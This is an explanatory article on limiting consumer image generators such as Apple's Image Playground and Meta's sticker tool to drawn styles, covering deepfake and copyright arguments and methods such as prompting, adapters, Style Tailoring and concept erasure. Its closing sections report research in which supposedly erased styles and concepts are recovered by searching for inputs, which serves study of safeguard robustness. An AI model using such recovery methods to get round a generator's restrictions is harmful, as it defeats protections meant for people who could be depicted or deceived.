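# Restricting consumer image generators to drawn styles: safety, copyright and usefulness

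## Image generators with a limited choice of styles

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description into a picture. Most can imitate a photograph, an oil painting or a cartoon, but a few consumer products have offered only a short list of drawn styles. The best-known is Image Playground, an app Apple includes on recent iPhones, iPads and Macs. When it came out in December 2024, Apple's own model in the app could make cartoons and illustrations but not photorealistic images.

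Limiting an image generator to drawn styles bears on disputes about safety, copyright and usefulness. A drawing is presumably harder to pass off as evidence of a real event. It can still show a real person, insult a group or copy a film studio's character, though, and someone who needs a realistic picture has to go elsewhere. How much protection the limit gives, and whether that is worth the loss of realistic pictures, depends first on what exactly is restricted.

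### From a prompt to an image

The user types a written request, called a prompt, such as "a dog with a birthday cake". Many generators pass the prompt to a diffusion model, which starts from random noise, like the static on an untuned television, and removes the noise step by step, guided by the text. Apple (2024) listed a diffusion model, intended to help users "express themselves visually", among the systems it had built for its devices.

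Image generators have three main parts, which *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes in a model small enough to run on a phone. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning. A second network, the denoiser, works on a compressed version of the image called a latent. The latent starts as pure noise, and the denoiser removes a little of it on each pass until a picture forms. A decoder then expands the finished latent into the pixels that the user sees.

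The denoiser learns from captioned images. Developers add a known amount of random noise to an image and have the network estimate that noise from the noisy image and its caption. Training reduces the squared difference between the added noise and the network's estimate, averaged over many images and noise levels (Sinha, Sun and colleagues, 2023, *Text-to-Sticker*). After enough training, the network can start from pure noise and remove the part that does not fit the text. Different starting noise produces a different image for the same text.

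Users do not have to say how the picture should look. A prompt such as "a dog with a birthday cake" gives only the subject and leaves the style to the model. Users can also include a style, as in "a pencil sketch of a dog with a birthday cake", and an ordinary generator will try to match both the subject and the style.

### Subject and style

Those two instructions concern subject and style. The subject is what the picture shows, here a dog and a cake in some arrangement, and the style is how the picture looks.

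An image generator can show a dog with a birthday cake in a photorealistic or a stylised way. A photorealistic image looks as if it had been taken by a camera. The dog has separate hairs and a wet nose, candlelight falls on one side of its muzzle, and the kitchen behind it is out of focus. A friend who received the picture might ask whose dog it was. A stylised image is visibly drawn or animated. In a still from a 3D animated film, the dog has eyes too large for its head and smooth, rounded fur, and the icing shines like plastic. The image still has light, depth and a kitchen, but viewers would not think the dog was real. A pencil sketch, which is also stylised, has outlines, some hatching for shadow, and blank paper instead of a kitchen.

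Diffusion models settle the content and style of an image at somewhat different times. Sinha and colleagues at Meta observed that the denoising steps closest to pure noise determine the coarse content, while those closest to the finished picture determine the fine detail that gives the image its style. The model therefore places the dog and the cake early and adds the fur or the pencil strokes late. The split is a matter of degree, but it helps explain why developers can change the look of a model's images without teaching it again what a dog is.

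In their cartoon sticker project, Sinha and colleagues judged style by colour, sharpness, linework, layout and shading, among other things. Ordinary raters did well at checking whether a sticker matched its prompt but poorly at checking whether it met the style criteria, so the team used design experts for the style checks. Judging whether a cartoon fits a particular house style takes expertise that isn't needed to tell an obvious photograph from an obvious cartoon.

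Layout fits awkwardly on that list because it concerns what goes where in the picture as much as how the picture looks. Apple's styles also combine the two. Apple's *New features available with iOS 18* (2024) defines the Illustration style by simple shapes, clean lines and flat blocks of colour, but also by exaggerated characters and minimal backgrounds. The Animation style has a modern 3D look and detailed surroundings. A user who switches the birthday dog from Animation to Illustration may therefore lose the kitchen as well as the texture of the fur.

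Apple's limit ruled out photorealistic images but still allowed realistic drawings. In a December 2024 press release, Apple (2024) described its third style, Sketch, as using technical lines and vibrant colour to produce "realistic drawings". A drawing can be realistic in the sense that it is accurate and detailed, like an old botanical plate, without anyone mistaking it for a photograph.

### Style restrictions and content filters

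A style restriction limits how a generator's images may look, while a content filter limits what they may depict. A content filter can refuse requests that contain certain words, check the finished picture before the user sees it, or do both. According to Apple's 2024 overview of its models, the company's system scans both inputs and outputs.

In 2025, Apple's Image Playground restricted both the style and the content of images. If a user asked for a dog with a birthday cake, the app would draw it, but its menu had no photographic option. This style restriction affected only how the picture looked. If the user added a shotgun, the content filter would reject the request, whatever the style. MacRumors' *Everything You Need to Know About Image Playground*, a guide to the app, lists "shotgun" and "machine gun" among the words that the app rejects with the message "Unable to use that description".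 The app allows "gun" and "pistol".

The same guide shows that a filter can work without refusing outright. The word "blood" produced a red-tinted background with no blood in it. The app also rejected words for drugs, the names of some countries, and copyrighted characters.

Style restrictions and content filters are independent, so a product can have either, both or neither. A generator that drew any subject, but only in pencil, would have a style restriction and no content filter. Many general-purpose generators have a content filter and no style restriction. They can produce both photographs and paintings, but they block certain subjects in every style. An image model that a hobbyist downloads and runs at home without any checks has neither.

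A content filter can block acceptable requests and let unacceptable ones through. Google's *Create images with Pixel Studio* warns that the phone app's filters may block some images unintentionally, and Android Central's *How to use Pixel Studio* cautions that some offensive pictures may get past the safeguards. A style restriction treats every request the same way, turning both harmless and malicious ones into cartoons. This makes it simple to state and easy for users to understand, but by itself it does nothing about a picture whose harm lies in its subject.

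### Image Playground from 2024 to mid-2025

Apple announced Image Playground on 10 June 2024 as part of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for its devices. Apple (2024) promised "fun images in seconds", generated on the device in one of three styles, Animation, Illustration or Sketch. Separately from the style, the user could type a description, add ready-made concepts such as costumes and places, and pick a person from the photo library to appear in the image. One of Apple's demonstrations was a birthday greeting, an animated picture of a friend with balloons and a cake, as reported in PetaPixel's *Apple Intelligence Brings Generative AI to Photo Editing*. The photography site took the three-style menu to rule out photorealistic deepfakes, synthetic media of real people or events that could pass for authentic.

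Image Playground's third style, Sketch, arrived late. In November 2024 the public test versions offered only Animation and Illustration, as MacRumors reported in *'Sketch' Style Option Still Coming to Image Playground* (2024). Sketch already worked in Image Wand, a companion tool in the Notes app that turns a rough drawing into a finished image. The public release followed on 11 December 2024 with iOS 18.2 for the iPhone and the matching updates for the iPad and Mac. It had the same two styles, and Apple promised to add Sketch later. Sketch reached Image Playground with iOS 18.4 on 31 March 2025, according to Axios' *Apple rolls out iOS 18.4 with new AI tools* (2025).

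By then the app had a text box for the subject and, behind a plus button, a menu of three styles, according to Popular Science's *How to use the best new features in iOS 18.4*. The limited styles set it apart from most of the market. In December 2024, PetaPixel's *Apple’s Text-to-Image AI ‘Image Playground’ Targets Fun, not Photorealism* contrasted Apple's deliberately cartoonish images with the photorealism that Google, Samsung and the large AI companies pursued.

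Genmoji arrived on the iPhone and iPad in the same December release. It makes new emoji from a description, such as Apple's example, "dog on a surfboard". Users could also base a Genmoji on a photograph of a friend or relative. Genmoji had no menu of styles, because every result had to sit in a line of text beside ordinary emoji. Users are unlikely to feel this as a restriction, since few people want a photorealistic emoji, but they may wonder why an app that offers to make "images" won't make every kind.

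The restriction applied only to Image Playground and its companions. The update that delivered the app also connected Apple's Writing Tools to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which could generate pictures to go with users' text. Apple had advertised these in June as coming in "a wide variety of styles". iPhone owners who wanted something other than a cartoon could therefore make it on the same device from the day the app arrived. In June 2025 Apple announced that it would bring ChatGPT's styles into Image Playground with iOS 26. AppleInsider noted that ChatGPT had fewer restrictions than Apple's own version. Apple's own model gained photorealistic output with iOS 27 in September 2026.

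### Meta's stickers and Google's Pixel Studio

Meta offered a drawn style as a feature before Apple did. In *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023), it announced a tool for WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram and Facebook Stories that turned a text prompt into several small stickers within seconds. The tool made only sticker-style images, but its underlying model, Emu, could make photorealistic ones, and the same announcement offered those to American users through Meta's chatbot. As with Apple, the limit applied to one feature, and the company made no general promise to avoid photorealism.

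Google's Pixel Studio is a less clear case. The app came with the Pixel 9 phones in August 2024 and combined a diffusion model on the phone with Imagen 3, a larger model in the cloud, according to Google's *The new Pixel 9 phones bring you the best of Google AI* (Rakowski, 2024). It offered seven styles at launch: freestyle, 3D cartoon, video game, cinematic, sketch, anime and sticker. Android Authority's *Here are 30+ Pixel Studio creations* reports that an older version of the app also had a "realistic" style, which had since disappeared. According to Smartprix's *Pixel Studio*, freestyle picked one of the other six styles at random.

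Pixel Studio has a longer list of styles than Apple's Image Playground, but it is better described as a general image generator that leans towards stylised pictures than as a style-restricted product. Its cinematic style imitates the photographic look of film. TechRadar compared the two apps in April 2025, in *Pixel Studio on the Pixel 9 now lets you generate AI images*, and found that Pixel Studio could produce much more realistic images than Image Playground, which seemed capable only of cartoons.

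Pixel Studio's strictest limit at launch was a ban on depicting people. Reviewers had to use animals and cartoon characters instead, and Google told users that it was working on support for people. Apple's Image Playground let users depict people they knew, such as a friend or a sister, but only as drawings, while Pixel Studio's images could look much more like photographs. Google dropped the ban in the spring of 2025. It has since switched off image creation in Pixel Studio and now directs users to Gemini, its general AI assistant.

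## The case for allowing only drawn images

On 11 June 2024, the day after Apple announced Image Playground, three of its executives joined John Gruber on Daring Fireball's *The Talk Show* (2024). Gruber asked whether it was a coincidence that none of Image Playground's three styles was photorealistic. John Giannandrea, then in charge of machine learning and AI strategy, answered that "you don't want to make it easy to make deepfakes", according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence keeps AI-generated images playful to avoid deepfake risks*. He added that Apple had no reason to do so in the first version of the product, and that people could still use plenty of other tools.

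Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, said Apple wanted pictures for fun and expressive communication and was not trying to create an alternate reality. Nobody who saw the app's output would think that Giannandrea had been to the moon or that an alligator had ridden a surfboard, he said, and Apple wanted "no confusion on these points". Federighi's worry is broader than Giannandrea's. People who make deepfakes usually mean to deceive or hurt, but a joke can also mislead people once someone forwards it without the caption.

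Federighi returned to the subject in October 2024, in an interview with Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal*. His best-known line from it, "We help purvey accurate information, not fantasy", was about photo editing, though it is easy to mistake for a defence of cartoons. Stern had been trying Clean Up, Apple's tool for removing objects from photographs, on a stray water bottle. According to TechSpot, she then pointed out that Google and Samsung let users add things to a photograph, such as a lion or an explosion, and Federighi used the line to explain why Apple did not. PetaPixel's *Apple Wants to Keep Smartphone Photos True to Real Life* gives a fuller version of his answer, in which he connected the line to people's reliance on photographs as a guide to reality. Apple had argued internally even about letting users remove something like the water bottle, since it had really been there.

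Separately in the same interview, he told Stern that Apple had made sure Image Playground's images were not photorealistic, and "not because the underlying model couldn't generate something photorealistic". The company never wanted anyone to wonder whether Stern had really worn the fuzzy hat in her picture, according to TechRadar's *Accuracy over fantasy*. His line about fantasy would be a poor defence of Image Playground, which is meant to produce fantasy, such as alligators on surfboards. But both statements show a concern for trust in photographs. Apple limited how far users could alter real ones and kept invented scenes from looking like them.

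### Four premises

Commentators had begun to give reasons for the three-style limit before Giannandrea spoke. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison called it a clever way to address some of the ethical objections to image generators (*Thoughts on the WWDC 2024 keynote on Apple Intelligence*, 2024). The first three premises below are his, and the fourth generalises Giannandrea's remark about other tools.

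1. Without photorealism, users cannot make deepfakes or offensive photos of people.
2. An obvious drawn style shows that an image is AI-made, without a watermark.
3. A fixed menu of styles cannot copy a particular artist.
4. Refusing to make misuse easy is worthwhile even though other tools exist.

Read literally, premise 1 is close to true by definition, since a generator that makes nothing like a photograph makes no offensive photographs. The restriction must still hold for every prompt, and the drawings must stay recognisable as drawings after people shrink, crop and repost them. However, the premise has much bearing on safety only if the harm comes from viewers mistaking the picture for a photograph. A fake picture of a politician accepting a bribe does harm in this way, because someone who knows it is a drawing learns nothing about the politician from it. But a cruel drawing of a classmate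 may hurt her even if nobody mistakes it for a photograph.

Matthew DeForrest's *Why I Suspect there is an Absence of Photorealism* makes the protective argument by citing reports that middle-school pupils in Florida and California had used AI to make photorealistic nudes of their classmates. He thought that avoiding photorealism was an obvious way for Apple to stay clear of such abuse, and that most users would lose little by it, since a drawn gazebo gets the idea across in a presentation. But this case is harder for the argument, because pupils who pass such a picture around may know that it is fake. If the restriction helps here, it must be because a realistic nude humiliates its victim more than a drawn one does, which is a different claim from saying that drawings deceive nobody. A nudity filter would also block the picture in any style.

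Axios went further in *Apple has a style problem* (2024), saying that the limited styles would make it harder to produce disturbing or illegal images and would reduce problems with bias and historical inaccuracy. But a cartoon can be as historically inaccurate as a photorealistic image, and a generator that draws every surgeon as a man does so in all three of Apple's styles. Any reduction in these problems would have to come from limits on what the images can depict, or from viewers holding cartoons to a lower standard.

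Premise 2 conflates knowing that no camera recorded a scene with knowing that a computer made the picture. A drawn look shows only the first, because people draw cartoons too. To know the second, viewers would have to tell the look of Image Playground, or of AI pictures in general, from human work. David Sparks wrote in *Apple’s Image Playground* that every image he made in a test version of the app unmistakably read as AI-generated. But he writes about Apple products and knew where the pictures came from, so his impression is weak evidence of what a relative would think on receiving one in a group chat.

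A drawn style can be harder to remove than a label. Developers can label an AI image with a watermark, which is an often invisible signal that software can read, or with metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the picture. 9to5Mac pointed out that common tools can remove metadata and that a screenshot loses it. A drawn style remains visible in a screenshot. The site was discussing an animated picture that Federighi had generated of his dog, which nobody would mistake for a photograph, even without a label. Apple did rely on labels for Clean Up, whose results still look like photographs. TechSpot noted that Apple recorded the edit in the metadata and tagged the picture "Modified with Clean Up" in the Photos app.

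Willison also wondered whether people would be more willing to share AI images that looked openly artificial, since nobody would need to ask awkward questions about how the images were made. That would be a benefit even for pictures that could never deceive anyone. But it would depend on people objecting more to hiding the use of AI than to the use itself, which many illustrators do object to.

Premise 3 holds only if the menu is the sole way to choose a style. Image Playground also accepted typed descriptions, so the app would have to ignore or refuse requests for a named painter's style. The styles on the menu must also not belong to anyone in particular. 9to5Mac compared the Animation style to Pixar's computer-animated films, and iDrop News' *Where is Apple Intelligence Getting Its Data?* called the app's pictures "almost Pixar-like". The premise also covers only the generator's output.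 An illustrator may still object to a model being trained on thousands of her drawings, even if it never reproduces her style.

Willison thought Apple might have trained the image model entirely on ethically licensed data, given its limited styles, but he had seen no details. Apple (2024) wrote the same day that it trained its foundation models, the large general models behind its AI features, on licensed data and on public material collected by its web crawler, but it did not describe the image model's data separately. Willison's guess is therefore unconfirmed, and Apple's use of crawled material gives some reason to doubt it.

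Premise 4 requires that some people who would make a deepfake with a button on their phone would be unwilling to look for another tool. This is plausible for a bored teenager and much less so for someone running a fraud. Drawings must also be less useful for abuse than photorealistic images, because otherwise Apple would prevent nothing by withholding realism. Finally, the abuse prevented must outweigh what everyone else loses.

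Apple made one of the other tools more convenient when it connected ChatGPT to Writing Tools. In the June 2024 keynote, Apple said that people could use ChatGPT free and without an account. They had to switch the connection on, and Apple promised to ask before sending anything to ChatGPT. These steps might stop someone acting on a whim, but they are a small obstacle compared with finding and installing another app.

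Giannandrea may have been talking about responsibility as well as consequences. The same evening in San Jose, the executives said that if a user asked for help with a text on a harmful subject, Apple would not introduce or amplify the harm, but would not refuse to proofread the text. A company that objects to contributing harm itself has a reason to withhold deepfakes even if every disappointed user goes to a competitor. On this reading, premise 4 does not require the total number of deepfakes to fall. Giannandrea's phrase "first version" fits this reading less well, because a company that objected to supplying deepfakes on principle would presumably object in the second version too.

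### Other explanations for the limit

Apple may also have had reasons it did not give, such as being unable to offer good photorealistic images in 2024. Image Playground ran on the device, which Apple (2024) promoted as letting users make as many pictures as they liked, but this meant the model had to be small enough for a phone. Stephen Hackett, in 512 Pixels' *A Look at Apple Intelligence’s Image Creation Tools*, written on the day of the public release, suspected that Apple wanted to avoid the trouble that lifelike images bring and that its technology "can't pull it off anyway". He asked readers not to look too closely at his hand in one of the cartoons, apparently because the tool had drawn it badly.

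Hackett was guessing, and Federighi had denied the point two months earlier. The denial is somewhat credible because Federighi ran software engineering at Apple and knew what the model could do, but Apple had an interest in presenting a limitation as a choice. Federighi may also have used "underlying model" to mean the model before Apple adapted it to the three styles. He did not say how convincing its photorealistic images were, and a model that can produce such images might still get most hands wrong.

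DeForrest took Clean Up as a sign that Apple's models could handle photographic detail, because the tool has to invent a believable patch of photograph wherever it removes an object. He guessed that repairing part of a picture demands less of a phone than making a whole one, but noted that Apple could have sent the work to its servers. The image model Apple has since introduced, in 2026, does produce photorealistic pictures, and Apple says it runs on servers. This is consistent with Hackett's suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the newer model also edits photographs and works at many sizes, and either task might have required a larger machine.

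Apple may also have wanted to protect its brand. Google had paused part of Gemini earlier in 2024 after complaints about the images it made, and Inverse's *Apple's New AI Image Generators Are Its Riskiest Experiment Yet* warned that Apple was taking on the same kind of risk. Sparks thought Apple's caution made sense because its customers expect its products to be safe. He also found that the app would not draw a friend holding a Mac mini, one of Apple's own computers. That refusal came from a content filter, so it is evidence of Apple's caution but does not explain why the app lacks a photographic style. The brand explanation is an inference by outsiders, and it is hard to test because a company worried about bad publicity from deepfakes would behave much like one worried about the harm they cause.

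The two motives, protecting the company's name and protecting the people pictured, lead to different decisions about ChatGPT. If a user makes an ugly picture with OpenAI's model, the embarrassment falls mainly on OpenAI, but the person in the picture is no better off. A company worried only about its name could therefore connect its phones to ChatGPT and still limit its own model to cartoons, as Apple did. But Apple also asked users first, which fits the view that people may choose riskier tools for themselves if they know whose tool they are using.

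Apple's aim of making the app simple is better documented. Apple told keynote viewers that they had "no need to engineer the perfect prompt". Axios thought the narrow choice helped people who are not artists make something quickly while still feeling that they had made decisions. However, Apple never said that it left out photorealism to keep the app simple. Beginners can manage four styles as easily as three, so the aim of simplicity explains the short menu but not the lack of a photographic option.

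Apple has not publicly given copyright as a reason for the limit. It announced the three styles without giving a reason, and in the June and October interviews its executives talked about deepfakes and confusion. Its four principles for responsible AI, published in June 2024, cover useful tools, stereotypes, misuse and privacy. Others have linked the limit to copyright. Willison presented copyright as an advantage of the design, without claiming to know Apple's motives. iDrop News wrote that the tendency of image models to copy "may be partly why" Apple had avoided realism.

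iDrop News was commenting on Engadget's *Artists criticize Apple's lack of transparency around Apple Intelligence data*, in which illustrators, a sculptor and others complained that Apple would not say where its training material came from. Apple did not respond to Engadget's specific questions. In a later disclosure, Apple (2026) stated that its training data included works under intellectual property rights, some of them licensed, and that it had collected images for training since 2020. It did not connect any of this to the choice of styles. When it introduced the photorealistic model later that year, it repeated the four principles almost word for word and did not explain why photorealism had become acceptable.

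## How a generator is held to one style

The case for drawn images depends on the generator keeping to its drawn styles whatever the user types. Developers can enforce this through the app's menu, the prompt, the model's training or a check on the finished picture. Some of these methods only steer the model away from photorealistic images, while others try to remove its ability to make them.

### Menus and added words

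The simplest method is to let users choose only from a fixed list of styles. Apple lets other companies build Image Playground into their apps, and its developer reference page, *ImagePlaygroundStyle*, lists the three styles and an "all" option that allows any style. That option presumably covered only those three while Apple's own model had no others. In 2026 Apple kept the three names as presets but also let users type their own style.

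A menu limits users to selecting the styles it lists, but it doesn't guarantee that the picture will match the selected style, because users can also type a prompt. If someone picks Sketch and types "a photograph of a dog", the model receives conflicting instructions, and the result depends on how the developer connected the menu to the model.

One way to hold a generator to one style is to add words to the prompt. The user types "a dog with a birthday cake", and the app sends the model "a dog with a birthday cake, flat cartoon, thick outlines". Developers call this kind of careful wording prompt engineering. This method needs no training, and a developer can change the style in an afternoon. But the model can still make photorealistic images, so the restriction fails when the user's words have more influence on the image than the added ones.

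Added words can also make the model worse at following the rest of the prompt. Sinha and colleagues tried this method first for Meta's cartoon stickers, with design experts choosing the words. With an early version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, only 31% of the stickers matched their prompts. Meta's own model, Emu, reached 76%, but it kept drawing similar subjects in similar poses. It also often failed when a prompt had two subjects, such as when it was asked for a leopard with a wolf and drew a leopard with a wolf's head.

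A prompt also can't produce a style that the model has never learned. Choi, Shin and colleagues point out in *Style-Friendly SNR Sampler for Style-Driven Generation* (2026) that prompts are rarely enough when a style was missing from the training data or is hard to describe. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write detailed descriptions of reference pictures, and image generators given those descriptions often got the colours wrong. This matters less for an app that offers only "cartoon" or "sketch", which most models have learned well.

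### Fine-tuning and adapters

Developers can also train the model to draw in the wanted style without an instruction in the prompt. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of chosen images until its pictures look like them. A product with three styles would need three full copies of the model, which is a lot to store on a phone.

Adapters let all the styles share one base model, so each style doesn't need its own copy. An adapter is a small set of extra weights (the numbers a network learns in training) added to the base model. The developer trains only the adapter, and the phone switches adapters when the user changes style. Apple said an adapter for its on-device language model, which has about three billion weights, typically takes up tens of megabytes.

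An adapter that turns everything into a sketch leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so it does not erase the base model's ability to make photorealistic images. This doesn't affect users of an app that always loads an adapter, but it would matter if the base model became available without one. Fine-tuning the whole model changes its original weights, but the model may still be able to make photorealistic images.

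Either way, the model tends strongly towards the style, though how strongly depends on the training. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX, a recent open model, on a picture in a "glowing" style with a dark background and blue light. With the usual training settings, the model made a sloth's fur glow but missed the background and the lighting, because it had learned the style as a property of objects rather than of the whole picture.

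### Meta's sticker recipe

Sinha and colleagues developed Style Tailoring in 2023 to make stickers that looked good, matched the prompt, varied between attempts and kept to a house style. Safety was not their aim, but their method is still a useful example because it turned a model that could make photorealistic images into one that draws.

"Text-to-Sticker" used the smallest version of Emu, which makes images 256 pixels square. Given only the prompt "an angry hippo", one of those in the paper, Emu would probably have produced something like a wildlife photograph. Adding style words would have produced a sticker, but probably with much the same hippo each time.

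The team first fine-tuned Emu on 21 million captioned, sticker-like images, which they found through hashtags such as #stickers and #cartoon. Software discarded images that matched their captions poorly or contained a lot of text. This stage took about 19,200 hours of processor time on A100 AI training chips. Afterwards the model could draw a hippo in many ways, but the quality and style were as mixed as in the images it had learned from.

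The next set of images trained the model to follow prompts. The team combined 36 emotions with a list of people and animals to make thousands of short prompts, such as one for an angry hippo, and used the model to generate five stickers for each. Human raters then passed or failed every sticker on its quality and its match to the prompt. About 38% of the stickers of animals with emotions passed. Other prompts covered actions ("a bear drinking coffee"), pairs of animals and whole scenes. The set came to about 14,700 stickers.

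For the house style, design experts picked another 4,235 stickers by hand. They chose from pictures that the original Emu had made with carefully written style words, because these came closest to the look they wanted. But the original Emu was so unreliable with two subjects that the experts' set contained only prompts with one. A model trained on this set alone would have no examples of two subjects together, such as a turtle giving a present to a rabbit.

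Style Tailoring trains on the raters' stickers and the experts' stickers together, assigning each set to different denoising steps. When the team trained on the raters' stickers first and then on the experts', the second round undid some of what the model had learned in the first.

The steps have numbers, t, from T = 1,000 for pure noise down to 0 for the finished picture. In training, ε is the noise that the developers added to a sticker, and ε̂ is the network's estimate of that noise, given the noisy sticker, its caption and t. The quantity that training reduces, L, has a content part and a style part:

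L = C + S

C = the average of ‖ε − ε̂‖² over the raters' stickers, for T′ < t ≤ T

S = the average of ‖ε − ε̂‖² over the experts' stickers, for 0 ≤ t ≤ T′

Both parts use the ordinary squared error of a diffusion model. They differ only in their stickers, and the cutoff T′ determines which set the network learns from at each step. Sinha and colleagues chose T′ = 900, so the network learned the 100 noisiest steps from the raters' stickers and the other 900 from the experts' stickers.

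When a user later asks for an angry hippo, the model starts from noise at t = 1,000. By t = 900 it has roughed out one bulky animal, perhaps with its mouth open, using what it learned from the raters' stickers. Over the remaining steps it adds the outlines, flat colours and shading that it learned from the experts' stickers. A modified decoder makes the blank area around the animal transparent, so the user gets a cut-out hippo.

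### Why content comes first

The cutoff works because noise hides fine detail before it hides large shapes. In heavy snowfall, a person can still make out a hippo after losing sight of its whiskers. *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2025) shows mathematically that fine detail has a weaker signal relative to the noise at every step, and that the noise overwhelms it faster.

Generation runs this process backwards, so fine detail comes last, as *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) also explains. At t = 950, noise hides the outlines in the training images, so the network can learn roughly where the hippo stands but little about outline thickness.

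However, style includes more than fine detail. Choi and colleagues gave FLUX a prompt for a raccoon wearing an astronaut helmet and added style words, such as "cartoon" or "sticker", for only part of the denoising. When they left out the style words during the first 10% of the steps, the picture lost much of its style, and adding the words afterwards did not bring it back. When they used the style words only at the start, the picture kept most of its style. A cartoon's broad areas of colour and its lighting are large features too, so the model sets them early.

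This seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues, who assigned the noisiest 10% of the steps to content. The difference may be partly because the raters' images were already stickers. Even the noisiest steps were trained on simple, flat pictures, and only the finer details of the house style had to come from the experts' set. The two models may also add noise at different rates, in which case 10% of the steps would cover a different range of noise in each.

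*TRACE* (2026) reports that when a model redraws an existing picture in a new style, starting from a very noisy version leaves more freedom to change the style but risks altering the layout or the identity of objects. Starting from a nearly clean version preserves the content but leaves little room for the new style, so the method starts in between. A developer restricting a generator to one style therefore probably can't let a photographic model generate most of the picture and then add pencil lines at the end, because the style has to influence the picture almost from the start.

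### Keeping to the style and obeying the prompt

Sinha and colleagues compared several versions of their model. To measure style, they used a network that turns images into numbers and calculated the distance between a large set of generated stickers and about 4,150 stickers that the design experts had chosen separately. A smaller distance means a closer match. They measured variety by how much two pictures from the same prompt differed, and they asked human raters whether each sticker matched its prompt.

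| Version of the model | Distance from the house style (lower is closer) | Variety (higher is more varied) | Stickers matching the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emu with style words only | 168 | 0.469 | 76.0% |
| After the 21 million sticker-like images | 797 | 0.696 | 82.4% |
| Then the raters' stickers only | 374 | 0.570 | 91.1% |
| Then the experts' stickers only | 265 | 0.458 | 74.3% |
| Then the raters' stickers, followed by the experts' | 301 | 0.466 | 85.3% |
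| Then Style Tailoring | 291 | 0.541 | 88.3% |

In the paper's main result, Style Tailoring beat style words alone by 14% on visual quality, 16.2% on matching the prompt and 15.3% on scene variety, all in relative terms. The share of stickers that met the quality guidelines rose from 65.2% to 74.3%, or about nine percentage points, and the share that matched their prompts rose by about twelve points.

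Style Tailoring did worse than style words alone on the measure of style, though, with a distance of 291 against 168. Sinha and colleagues had expected plain Emu, prompted with style words, to do better because the experts had picked the reference stickers from its pictures. The comparison therefore does not show that fine-tuning holds a generator to a style less firmly than added words do.

The trade-off is clearer among the versions that went through the same first stage. Training on the raters' stickers alone gave the best match to prompts, at 91.1%, but left the model fairly far from the house style. Training on the experts' stickers alone brought it closest to the style but cut the match to 74.3%, below even plain Emu. Style Tailoring did better on both measures than training on one set after the other, but its match to prompts was still almost three percentage points lower than with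 the raters' stickers alone.

Raising the cutoff, T′, had a similar effect. In a separate set of measurements, Sinha and colleagues raised it from 600 to 900, which gave the experts' stickers more of the steps. The distance from the house style fell from 260 to 204 and variety fell slightly, while about three-quarters of the stickers still matched their prompts. At T′ = 950, which left the raters' stickers only the 50 noisiest steps, the share that matched fell to 70%.

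A strict style can therefore also harm people who are happy with a cartoon, because they may get a cartoon of the wrong thing. Some of this problem may have come from the experts' set, which had no pictures with two subjects, and a better set might have reduced it. The method also worked for a second, 3D-looking style, so it did not depend on flat stickers.

These measurements are less informative about safety. The style distance compares whole sets of pictures, so one photorealistic image among thousands of stickers would hardly change it. Someone worried about deepfakes would want to know how often the model makes such an image. Sinha and colleagues did not report a rate, but they wrote that the model occasionally made one when a prompt contained an extremely rare concept that was missing from its training data. They suggested continually adding new concepts to that data.

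For a sticker maker, an occasional photorealistic picture of an obscure object is a cosmetic fault. The same picture would break a company's promise never to produce photorealism, although it would probably do little harm unless it showed a person.

### Leaving a style out of the training data

A developer could go further and train a model from scratch on drawings alone. The model should then produce little photographic detail, even when a prompt is confusing. This seems to be the most reliable method, but the developer would have to find millions of well-captioned drawings and keep every photograph out of the training data.

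In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) tried the reverse and trained a model only on photographs. They started with a large collection of photographs and removed any whose caption or appearance suggested art. In a manual check of 10,000 images before filtering, 315 contained some art, such as a sculpture or a tapestry. After filtering, about 70 in 10,000 still did. The final set had 9.1 million captioned images.

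The researchers then trained a small adapter for each of 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 of the artist's paintings. Human judges compared the results with pictures from Stable Diffusion, which had been trained on a great deal of art and was given only the artist's name. The judges preferred the adapted model's style in 76% of these comparisons, but in only 31.5% of comparisons with a stronger method that also used what Stable Diffusion had learned from art.

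A model trained on almost no art can thus still learn an artist's style from a few dozen pictures. A model trained only on drawings may similarly be able to learn to make photographs, but it might need many more examples, because a convincing photograph needs fine texture and consistent light, which drawings often leave out. Ren and colleagues had to train the adapter to add a style. People who use a closed app can't do that, but people who download a model can, so leaving photographs out of the training data protects better in an app than in a published model.

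Leaving a kind of image out of the training data may also narrow what the model can depict. Ren and colleagues' model did about as well as its rivals on pictures like those it had trained on, but its images were clearly worse than Stable Diffusion's on a standard collection of everyday scenes. It had also trained on far fewer images, so the lack of art in its training data may not be the reason.

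### Removing a style afterwards

Developers can try to remove a style from a finished model instead of retraining from scratch. Researchers call this concept erasure or unlearning. Developers adjust the model's weights until prompts for Van Gogh, for example, no longer produce anything like his paintings, while trying to keep the model's other output unchanged.

Erasure works well by ordinary tests. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) describes the removal of ten styles, including Cartoon, Cubism and Van Gogh. An automatic classifier judged 5,000 images for each style. The best method had a removal rate of 100% for six of the ten, and it did less damage to other styles and subjects than the version it improved on.

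Traces of a style can be hard to remove because a style affects the whole picture. *Obliviate* (2026) covers newer generators that build an image piece by piece instead of removing noise. Some rival methods meant to erase Van Gogh's style left his swirling skies in the pictures. The paper's own method removed them, although simple fine-tuning did slightly better on one of the three models tested.

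More thorough tests can reveal concepts that seemed to have been erased. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three art styles. With ordinary prompts, a classifier recognised the erased concept in at most 4.4% of the images. When they searched for inputs that might bring the concept back, the figure for one method rose to 71%. That method had trained the model to avoid the concept without removing its ability to generate it.

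The methods that erased concepts more thoroughly did more damage to unrelated ones. The method that left 71% of the erased concept recoverable preserved unrelated concepts best, with the classifier recognising them 75% of the time. Another method kept the erased concept below 1% in the same search, but the classifier recognised unrelated concepts only 52% of the time. Most of the concepts were objects, so these averages may not hold for styles alone.

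In one test, Lu and colleagues had the edited models finish pictures that the original model had begun. One edited model produced Van Gogh's style again after the original had completed only five of 50 steps. This fits Choi and colleagues' finding that the first tenth of the process determines much of the style.

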